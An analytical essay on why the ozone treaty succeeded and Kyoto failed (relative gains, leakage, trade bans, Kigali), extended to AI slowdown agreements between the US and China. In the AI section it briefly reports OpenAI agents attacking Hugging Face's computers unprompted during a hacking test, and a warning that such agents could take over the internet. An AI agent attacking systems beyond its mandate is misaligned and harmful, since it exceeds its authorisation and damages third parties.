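*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis of the protocol, calls the ten-year delay a cause of instability. A country that spends the ten years building CFC plants has more to lose when the limits arrive, and might then prefer to leave the treaty. But the developing countries stayed, and nearly all of them met the 2010 deadline. The worst known breach came later. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after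 the discovery.

### Paying China and India to join

China and India objected at Montreal that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for over 90 per cent of its CFCs. A ten-year delay in meeting the treaty's limits was not enough to persuade them to join. They made the same argument about carbon dioxide a few years later.

The rich countries needed other countries to join. The EPA had projected that without any controls, half of the ozone layer would be gone by 2100. If the United States alone met the Montreal limits, the loss would still be 49 per cent, because other countries would be using so much more of the ozone-depleting chemicals by then. With the treaty, the projected loss was 1.2 per cent.

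In London in June 1990, governments set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs developing countries face in complying with the treaty. Rich countries contribute according to the scale used for the United Nations budget. They promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, although Sunstein gives an initial figure of $400 million. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007, the rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion.

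This was a small sum for what it achieved. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries failed to use a fairly strong bargaining position. If the EPA projection was even roughly right, China and India could have asked for several times as much.

### Sunstein's figures for the two treaties

Sunstein explains the American position on each treaty by the treaty's projected costs and benefits for the United States. He takes the Montreal figures from an EPA study of the time and compiled the Kyoto figures from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table gives them in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

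| | Montreal Protocol | United States alone meets the Montreal limits | Kyoto Protocol | United States alone meets its Kyoto target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

On these figures, the United States should have made the Montreal cuts even if no other country did, but should have rejected Kyoto even if every other country complied.

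Most of the Montreal benefits are lives saved. EPA projected over five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. It also used a fairly low discount rate, which gave substantial weight to deaths far in the future. For Kyoto, Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because it did not limit emissions from developing countries. The estimated cost is $325 billion if Annex I countries trade allowances with one another, $852 billion without effective trading, and $91 billion with worldwide trading. The zero for acting alone is Sunstein's own rough assumption.

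All of these numbers are open to dispute. Sunstein gives a rough estimate of about $900 billion for Montreal's net benefit to the whole world, far less than EPA's figure for the United States alone, but the two come from different studies and the world estimate stops at 2060. Even if EPA's estimate of the benefits were 170 times too high, the treaty would still have been worth joining. The conclusion about Kyoto is less certain, because the benefits would have to be 27 times higher to cover the cost with trading among Annex I countries, but only about eight times higher with worldwide trading. Kyoto's main purpose was also to lead to broader treaties, a possibility Sunstein leaves aside.

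Under the payoff formula for relative gains, rivalry explains little once these figures are included. The United States would reject a treaty worth −$313 billion to it at any r, including zero. With a gain of $3,554 billion, it would have joined at any r below 1 unless its rival stood to gain even more.

A cost-benefit study influenced the Reagan administration's debate over ozone controls, although governments do not simply follow such studies and Sunstein does not claim that senators read them. The budget office opposed strong controls and EPA wanted them, and the dispute lasted until the president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. No systematic analysis of the time contradicted that conclusion. For Kyoto, by contrast, a senator could choose between an early Clinton administration estimate that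 it would add $70 to $110 a year to the average family's energy bill and an industry-funded estimate of $2,700 per household.

The lawyer Daniel Magraw, commenting on Sunstein's article, objected that it played down the differences between the two problems and relied on a doubtful method. The second objection is stronger for Kyoto than for Montreal. Nobody in 1997 knew the cost of Kyoto to within a factor of ten, so the Senate was responding to a fear of high costs. This still fits Sunstein's argument, which is about how the costs and benefits looked to politicians.

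### Barrett's explanation: joining because others have joined

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) agrees that the ozone problem was unusually favourable, but argues that the treaty itself "made a huge difference". He credits its limits on consumption, its inclusion of all countries, its permanent cuts, its fund and, above all, its ban on trade with non-members.

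The trade ban makes membership more attractive as the treaty grows. Suppose a country would save $10 million a year by continuing to use CFCs, and earns $1 million a year from refrigerator sales to each trading partner. It would lose $5 million a year in sales by staying out if five partners had joined, and $20 million if 20 had. Once more than ten have joined, it gains by joining too, as does every country in the same position. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it, so countries outside it faced a large bloc from the start.

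The members must also be willing to carry out the threat, even though they lose trade as well. Barrett thinks leakage made the threat credible. If a member had kept buying CFC products from outside, its own manufacturers would have lost business to plants without limits. Leakage, which gives members a reason to leave most treaties, therefore gave them a reason to enforce the rules of this one.

Tipping can also fail. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) show that linking trade to a problem such as climate change produces, at best, a coordination game, in which all countries may join the agreement or all may stay out. In their laboratory experiments, the link sometimes helped cooperation and sometimes hurt it, depending partly on how much the players stood to gain from trade.

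Members never had to impose the Montreal trade bans. Barrett takes this as proof that the threat worked, but it could also mean that the threat was unnecessary. South Korea's case supports his account. It had been expanding its CFC production, but it depended on exports of cars and electrical goods, and it joined in 1992. China and India fit his account less well. They joined only after they were offered money, more than two years after governments wrote the ban into the treaty. They exported few refrigerators at the time, so the ban mainly threatened their future exports. The ban and the money probably worked together, and it is hard to say which would have been enough on its own to bring China in.

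### Differences in the problem, and the relative-gains prediction

The economist Todd Sandler looks for the explanation in the nature of the public good rather than in the treaty. He and James Murdoch found that many countries had cut their CFC emissions before the protocol took effect, and by more than it required, which suggests that the cuts were already in their interest. Sunstein cautions that some of those countries may have cut early because they expected the treaty.

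Ozone loss harms every country, whereas gradual warming may benefit a few cold ones. Only a handful of large companies made CFCs, and they were also best placed to sell the replacements. ICI had led the resistance to controls in Europe, but by 1990 it saw a market in substitutes, and the European Community was asking for a complete phase-out. A coal company cannot switch to making wind turbines in the same way. But ozone loss harms some countries more than others. Skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, so India had less to gain than Britain did, which helps explain why India had to be offered money.

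Grundig (2006), in *Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains*, examined how well concern about relative gains explains cooperation on climate change, ozone depletion and trade. A government can withhold a tariff cut from a rival that refuses to reciprocate, but it cannot deny that rival the benefits of an intact ozone layer or a stable climate. A state that worries about its rival's gains should therefore find it harder to cooperate on either atmospheric problem than on trade. On this ground alone, ozone should have been about as hard as climate, so relative gains would have to explain the difference between them in another way.

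The United States joined the ozone treaty even though it let developing countries such as China delay their limits on refrigerants. Anyone who blames the US rejection of Kyoto on fear of a rival's relative gains therefore has to show that those gains mattered more there. They may have, because carbon limits affect the whole economy, and exempting China from them could have shifted far more industry than a delay on refrigerants. But for the same reason, Kyoto would also have cost the United States much more. Comparing the two treaties can't separate the effect of a large gain for China from the effect of a large cost at home.

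### Could members of a climate treaty ban trade with outsiders?

Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but the carbon dioxide from making a steel bar is released at the factory or the power station. Two identical bars from the same country may therefore have caused very different emissions. A carbon version of Article 4 would have to cover goods by how they were made, and Montreal's experts judged that kind of ban impracticable for a far smaller number of products. The European Union tries to calculate production emissions for a few basic materials, but it uses the results to tax imports rather than ban them.

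Barrett distinguishes two uses of trade restrictions. A charge equal to the carbon price offsets leakage but leaves a country free to do nothing. A ban meant to force countries to join could be much cruder, because members could refuse all goods from non-members without measuring the carbon in each product.

He doubts that anyone would believe such a threat. Harsher punishments usually do more harm to the country imposing them. Europe could refuse Chinese or American refrigerators with little trouble, but refusing all goods from either country would be a disaster for Europe as well. Narrow threats are easier to believe. After George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, the World Trade Organization ruled against him and the EU prepared tariffs on goods that included Florida citrus fruit. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect, less than a year before a presidential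 election.

A credible threat can also seem unjust. Barrett asks who would decide what each country owes and how severely to punish it. In 1997 a climate club would have consisted of rich countries punishing China for refusing to limit its emissions, which were about a seventh of the American level per person. China would probably have retaliated, and many other developing countries would have sympathised. The Montreal Protocol avoided most of this problem because it first offered developing countries a delay and then paid their costs.

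Members would also have to punish broken promises, or countries would join merely to escape the ban. In 2001, Kyoto's negotiators agreed that a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country could cancel this penalty by insisting on a generous limit for the next period before agreeing to it. Barrett warns that governments might respond to real penalties by agreeing to weaker targets.

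These doubts seem decisive against a ban covering all trade, but they are weaker for a single industry or gas. Barrett himself proposed splitting the climate problem into several treaties, including one modeled on the Montreal Protocol for three groups of industrial gases, among them hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs).

### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. They don't damage the ozone layer, but a tonne of the most common one warms the planet over a thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Kyoto covered them together with other greenhouse gases. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to cover them as well.

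The amendment uses the same measures as the original treaty. Every country must cut HFCs, but poorer ones can do so later, and the Multilateral Fund helps them pay for it. From 2033, members must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified the amendment.

| | United States and most rich countries | China and most developing countries | India, Pakistan, the Gulf states and a few others |
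|---|---|---|---|
| First limit | 10 per cent cut in 2019 | Freeze in 2024 | Freeze in 2028 |
| Final limit | 85 per cent cut in 2036 | 80 per cent cut in 2045 | 85 per cent cut in 2047 |

By 2025 more than 160 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, including China and India, which both did so in 2021.

HFC-23, one of these gases, allows an unusually direct comparison of the two treaties. It is a waste product of making another refrigerant, and under Kyoto, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying it. According to a 2007 estimate that Barrett cites, governments could have eliminated the emissions for less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant. Montreal's fund covers the cost of a change, so factories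 have less incentive to pollute in order to be paid for stopping.

When the US Senate considered the Kigali Amendment in September 2022, it first voted 96–0 for a declaration that China was no longer a developing country and that the United States should try to change China's status under the treaty. It then approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27, with China's easier schedule unchanged. Senators were as united against special treatment for China as they had been in 1997, but this time more than two thirds of them voted for an agreement that allowed it.

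The main change was in the cost. American chemical companies had developed replacements for HFCs and wanted to sell them. A law that Congress passed and Trump signed in December 2020 already required an 85 per cent cut by 2036, so ratifying added almost nothing to that burden. Staying out would have closed foreign markets to American HFCs from 2033, so Barrett's mechanism was working on the United States itself. The vote shows that the Senate can complain unanimously about China and still be willing to ratify. It does not show that senators would have accepted a large Chinese advantage, because China's advantage under the schedule was small.

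Kigali also rules out one possible explanation of Kyoto's failure, that countries won't all accept limits when the benefit is distant and widely shared. The benefit of cutting HFCs is a slightly cooler climate, which is as distant and widely shared as the benefit of cutting carbon dioxide, yet countries agreed on limits for all. But HFCs account for only about 2 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, come from relatively few factories and have substitutes, and nobody has tried the treaty's design on coal.

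### How much two treaties can prove

Sunstein warns that "there are only two data points here", Montreal and Kyoto. They differed in cost, benefit, the number of companies affected, whether those companies could sell a replacement, the trade ban, the fund and the terms for developing countries. Any one of these differences could have been decisive, or they may have mattered only in combination. Kigali adds only a little evidence, because it resembles Montreal in nearly all of these respects.

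Easier terms for a rival do not always prevent American ratification, however. The Senate has twice approved a treaty that gave China more time than the United States. CFC production could also have moved to countries outside the treaty, but governments prevented it.

These cases cannot show that Kyoto would have succeeded with Montreal's rules. An end date for the exemption would have answered Byrd's objection and taken away other senators' best argument, but the target would have cost American companies just as much. Montreal's success doesn't prove that its trade ban was necessary, because a treaty with the same benefits and fund but no ban might also have attracted every country. Testing this would require a treaty that was cheap to comply with and had no trade ban, or an expensive one that had a ban.

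## Whether AI cooperation would face the problems of climate or of ozone

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called on companies like his to slow the rate at which their models become more capable. When reporters asked President Trump about it the next day, he answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Anews, *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China*, 2026).

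On its face, Trump's statement is a much better example of relative-gains thinking than the Senate's 1997 vote on Kyoto. He named one rival and said the point was to stay ahead of it, whereas the senators had talked mostly about jobs, factories and fair shares.

Governments could limit AI by capping the computing power used to train a model, making companies wait before releasing it, or stopping them from building a stronger one until they have shown that their safeguards work. People who want such limits fear that advanced systems will escape their developers' control or help criminals carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons.

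### The race argument in Washington and Brussels

Trump's officials had been making the argument since early 2025. That February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and in July the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

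These remarks fit the relative-gains explanation because they are about one country's power and contain no complaint about allies. But Trump also said "negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. A president who thinks limits would prevent nothing has no reason to accept them, whatever China does.

American policy on computer chips is better evidence. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, even though its own chipmakers lose those sales. Only a government that puts some weight on holding China back would accept that loss. Trump said in November 2026 that he would keep the restrictions, though he might allow sales of older chips, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Officials also worry about particular military uses of the chips, but on Powell's account of relative gains,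 a rival's gain matters because the rival could put it to military use.

Congress has been less consistent. In 2025 some Republicans tried to stop American states from regulating AI for up to ten years, arguing partly that a patchwork of state laws would help China. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the proposal. Some senators wanted to protect children or their states' powers, and one of the proposal's champions voted to remove it once he had lost, so we can infer as little about motives from this vote as from the 95–0 vote. It does show that mentioning China is not always enough to win. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that a year later Congress was still divided over AI rules and had done little.

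Companies helped to spread the argument. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in an essay opposing safety regulation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Both men stood to profit from light regulation and public money. They may have been sincere, but the domestic explanation of Kyoto also predicts that people who would lose from a rule will talk about the foreigners who would gain from it.

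In Europe the complaint is about competitiveness. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on makers and users of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, partly because the technical standards were late, and it has since become law. The companies feared American competitors at least as much as Chinese ones. Their case was weaker than the steelmakers' in one respect, because the Act also covers foreign systems sold in Europe. The Act therefore works a little like a border carbon charge, which protects the home market but does nothing for exporters.

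### Promises that depend on what others do

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 it rewrote this policy and tied any pause to having a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning resembles the carbon leakage argument, since a pause achieves little if someone else builds the same system a month later. But if two companies with this policy are level, neither has to pause, even though the pressure to cut corners is greatest in a close race.

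Clinton's condition before Kyoto was easier to meet, because China could have met it by accepting a limit, whereas a competitor that wanted Anthropic to pause would have to fall behind. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, which is closer to Clinton's condition. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the software blog Tech Trenches, dismisses this as a pledge "that never has to be kept", because one rival will always refuse.

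An open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, argued for joint restraint. Two months later, Amodei (2026) borrowed its title for *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, a step Anthropic committed to unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because competition law may forbid such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

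Amodei said that coordination could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted tighter chip controls and stronger protection against model theft, so that Beijing could not overtake the United States during a slowdown. From China's side, this looks like a request to stay behind. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"* reports that the state-backed Global Times described the plan as a bid to curb Chinese AI, and that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked it to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models.

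European officials had the same suspicion about American support for limits on CFCs. Commercial motives did not make the ozone treaty a bad idea, but they are a reason to ask whether a proposal would restrain the party making it as much as that party's competitors.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before a developer passes each threshold. They thought common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Climate negotiations raise the same fear about competitiveness, but in AI many of the competitors are based close to each other.

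### Pauses that companies made alone

OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes acted without waiting for each other. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's software agents, unprompted, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that by August OpenAI was slowing development and release because of security and alignment concerns. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the company said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

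Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one more capable than any before it) to help build a better one. Its CEO, Amodei, wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the postponement, which let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

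Critics thought these steps too small, or impossible to check. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour near a cliff in fog. If dangerous systems were six generations of models away, six waits would add only 12 weeks. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. But the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A false statement there would carry legal penalties, so the delay was probably real.

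An earlier pause was a bigger competitive setback. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. They aren't evidence against free riding, because even a free rider takes steps that are in its own interest, as Kennard and Schnakenberg pointed out about climate policy. Fixing 18,000 security problems protects Anthropic's own secrets, and OpenAI had good reason to prevent its agents from attacking another company again. A year's delay that mainly protected the public would be stronger evidence against free riding, but neither company has offered one without conditions.

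### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi's visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the two statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", CBS News reports.

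The next round took place around a summit in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act alone in "major military actions" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

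Three days before the summit, the United States moved to close a loophole in its chip controls that let Chinese companies use American chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department required licences for chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and China threatened countermeasures.

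So far the two governments have agreed on measures that put neither at a disadvantage. An incident channel helps both equally, and neither wants a machine to start a war. This resembles the climate convention of 1992, under which countries reported their emissions but had no binding limits. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by Global Times after the summit, thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That seems right, and if Kyoto is a guide, agreement will be harder once somebody proposes a numerical limit.

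### A leakage rate for AI

An AI version of the leakage rate could measure progress in months instead of emissions in tonnes:

AI leakage rate = extra progress outside caused by the restraint ÷ progress given up inside

Suppose American companies slow down and after a year are six months behind where they would have been. If Chinese companies are one month ahead of where they would have been, perhaps because customers and investors moved to them, the leakage rate is 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

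If China simply carries on at its old speed, the rate is zero. The American lead still shrinks, but nothing has leaked. Senators Ford and Hagel blurred the same distinction in 1997. Both effects matter to someone worried about the lead, which changes as follows:

new lead = old lead − progress given up × (1 + leakage rate)

The table starts from an American lead of seven months and a slowdown that costs the United States six.

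| Leakage rate | Effect of the slowdown on Chinese progress | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 17 per cent | One month gained | None |
| 0 | None | 1 month |
| −50 per cent | Three months lost | 4 months |
| −100 per cent | Six months lost | 7 months |

The most interesting possibility is that the leakage rate is negative, meaning that delaying American models would also slow Chinese developers, who learn a good deal from them. In distillation, for example, Chinese developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than discovering everything themselves. Fullerton and colleagues found that carbon leakage could be negative in theory, and later work suggested the effect was weak, but in AI it might outweigh all the other effects.

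Nobody appears to have measured the rate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* comes nearest to an estimate, by combining two sets of figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The article attributes the difference of roughly six months to distillation.

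If American companies finished their models on schedule but released them six months later, Chinese companies would also learn from them about six months later. ChinaTalk's analyst concludes that the balance might hardly change, which corresponds to a rate near −100 per cent. A limit on computing power would shorten the American lead. Going from 16 times China's computing power to the same amount takes four halvings, so if all four together shortened the lead by 13 months, a rough calculation suggests that halving American companies' computing power once would shorten it by about three.

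Several of these numbers are uncertain. Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best ones in-house for months, so the true lead may be longer. The evidence on distillation is scarce. American companies have begun to block it, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in the data that outsiders harvest. If the blocking works, Chinese companies will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will also do less to slow them. All the estimates also extrapolate from a period when the United States was racing, and a Chinese government that saw a chance to take the lead might spend far more.

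The seven-month lag that Epoch found is also a partial guide to how long a unilateral pause can keep a dangerous ability from spreading. Most Chinese companies release their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. If an American company withholds a model that is good at breaking into computers, the public may have something similar about seven months later. But the lag measures how quickly followers catch up with a leader that keeps going, so it doesn't show what they would do if the leader slowed down, which is the concern with leakage.

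Leakage could also occur through the market for chips, as it does through the market for fuel. If American companies bought fewer chips, the price would fall and companies elsewhere would buy more. Export controls block part of this effect, whereas oil importers cannot stop other countries from buying cheaper oil. Fewer barriers limit leakage between American companies. A customer can move from Anthropic to OpenAI in an afternoon, and an engineer can move almost as quickly. The leakage rate is therefore probably higher for a pause by one company than for a pause by the whole American industry, just as it is higher when Denmark cuts emissions alone than when Europe does.

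A tonne of carbon emitted in Hebei cancels a tonne saved in Ohio, but nobody can add up AI progress this way. If the danger comes from the world's most advanced system, slowing the leader helps even when followers speed up, until one of them overtakes. Slowing the leader may do little good if the danger comes from many people having a fairly capable system.

### Climate, ozone and AI compared

| | Climate | Ozone | AI |
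|---|---|---|---|
| Key actors | Dozens of large emitters and nearly every industry | A few chemical companies, mostly American and European at first | Perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all American or Chinese |
| Cost of restraint | High and disputed | Low | Small for delays of weeks; unknown and possibly enormous for years |
| Who benefits from restraint | Nearly everyone, slowly and unequally | Everyone, light-skinned people most | Everyone, if it prevents a disaster; people who need new medicines may lose by waiting |
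| Substitutes | Poor in 1997, much better now | Ready within years, from the same companies | None for a more capable model |
| How easily activity moves | Probably 10 to 30 per cent leaks from a treaty among rich countries | Easily, without trade rules | Customers move in a day; training needs scarce chips and a great deal of power |
| Verification | Fairly good, from fuel statistics | Good, though one banned CFC went undetected for years | Large data centres are visible; what they are computing is not |
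| Trade levers | Border charges on a few goods | Ban on trade with non-members | Controls on advanced chips |
| Who may catch up | Developing countries exempt, with no end date | Developing countries got ten more years and money | No agreed terms; American policy is to prevent it |
| Military value | Indirect and slow | Almost none | Direct and large |

AI resembles the ozone case in that few companies build the most advanced systems and few make the chips they need. A treaty restraining a dozen companies would be far easier to run than one changing how the world drives, heats and farms. But the ozone treaty succeeded mainly because it was cheap compared with the harm it prevented, and because DuPont and ICI could sell the replacement. An AI company that accepts a limit has no replacement to sell. Rules might favour companies with good safeguards over careless ones, as Amodei hopes, but those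 companies would still give up the product their investors are paying for.

On benefits, AI is even less like ozone. By 1987 the American government had an estimate of skin cancer deaths that no systematic analysis contradicted. Amodei warns that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face, but with the same faults, could be able to take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He presents this as his own worry and gives no probability. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Senators disagreed about the climate in much the same way in 1997, and a large share of them never accepted that there was a problem to solve.

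For example, suppose a joint limit spares each country 5 in expected damage and lets China gain another 3 by catching up with the United States. The American gain is 5 and China's is 8, so the United States signs if it puts a weight of less than 5/8 on China's gain. A president who estimates the expected damage at 0.5 sees gains of 0.5 and 3.5, and signs only if the weight is below 1/7. With the same weight on China's gain, the first government would probably sign and the second probably would not. The formula understates the case for signing, because it counts the disaster China avoids against the agreement, even though an AI disaster in Shanghai might well harm San Francisco too.

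Evidence of danger could therefore change American policy even if the rivalry with China stays as it is. A serious accident would provide such evidence, but it would also do a lot of harm.

#### The right to catch up

At Kyoto, equal percentage cuts would have frozen the gap in emissions between the average American and the average Chinese person. An agreement to slow AI would have a similar effect. If both countries agree to advance at half speed, China stays behind by what is now seven months' progress for as long as the agreement lasts, and needs 14 months to cover that distance at the slower pace. If they agree instead to cap AI ability, China reaches the cap a little later than the United States and the American lead disappears.

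Washington would probably prefer the speed limit and Beijing the ceiling. Amodei's waiting period is a speed limit. OpenAI's thresholds are closer to a ceiling that rises as safeguards improve, and they would let a follower catch up while the leader waited to pass them. In the ozone treaty, rich countries settled a similar dispute by giving China ten more years and paying part of its costs. Such concessions were easier to make over refrigerators than they would be over AI, because an American president who let China catch up would have to explain it to people who had heard for years that the country that wins in AI will dominate the others.

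In arms control, China has also used the argument about catching up. When Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to talk about reducing nuclear risks, Global Times wrote that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller. Chinese officials could easily take the same position on AI as long as American companies have 16 times the computing power.

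### Chips as a substitute for the ozone trade ban

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed something close to the ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders. An international body would certify that a country enforces minimum standards on its own AI companies. Member states would refuse to import goods that contain or were made with AI from uncertified countries, and would refuse to export chips and other essential inputs to those countries. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, also wanted members to withhold chips from outsiders. He added that members should regulate their own developers and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined, so his plan has a counterpart to the ozone fund as well as to the ban.

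The import provisions of the Trager proposal have the same problem as the ozone treaty's abandoned ban on goods made with CFCs, because customs officers cannot tell whether a refrigerator was designed with AI. AI will also be used to make far more products than CFCs were.

The export half is more promising. Only a few companies make advanced chips or the machines that make them, and most are in the United States or allied countries. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee that access to these chips and machines was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). The United States also has a newer option, which is to restrict access to the models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model called Fable within days of its release, and the model went offline, as ChinaTalk's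 *Emergency Pod* describes.

But the ozone ban was useful because a country could escape it by complying, and American chip controls currently offer no such escape. China cannot gain access to the chips by restraining its AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Maintaining the controls in this way may keep China behind, but it gives China no reason to agree to coordinate on safety.

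There is a serious case against trading chips for promises. The ozone ban threatened to stop continuing trade, so a country that cheated would lose future sales. But chips work for years after delivery. If China bought a million, signed an agreement and then broke it, it would still have the chips. One compromise would be to rent out computing power from data centres in third countries, since the owner can cut off access. The November 2026 rule closes this route to Chinese companies, but Washington could use the same authority to reopen it in return for limits.

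This leverage also weakens with use. Trump conceded in November that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to sell them. The members also have to be willing to bear the cost, as Barrett stressed about trade threats in general. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, wants to sell to China, and Bessent has complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some of Nvidia's products. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the controls. Zvi Mowshowitz also supports them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If the lead is likely to shrink, the next few years would be the best time to bargain with it, but neither government has shown any sign of wanting to.

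### Arms control as a third model

Many people who think about AI treaties start from nuclear weapons instead, because neither environmental treaty limited anything that armies wanted. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) combines the models, proposing a scientific panel like the one on climate to establish the facts and something closer to arms control between the United States and China. Climate diplomacy is a reasonable model for the scientific panel, since the climate panel has worked much better than Kyoto did and countries can share a scientific assessment without giving up any advantage.

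Amodei also draws on arms control. He describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. He models the third, a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. It adds that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because nobody could detect them reliably from a distance.

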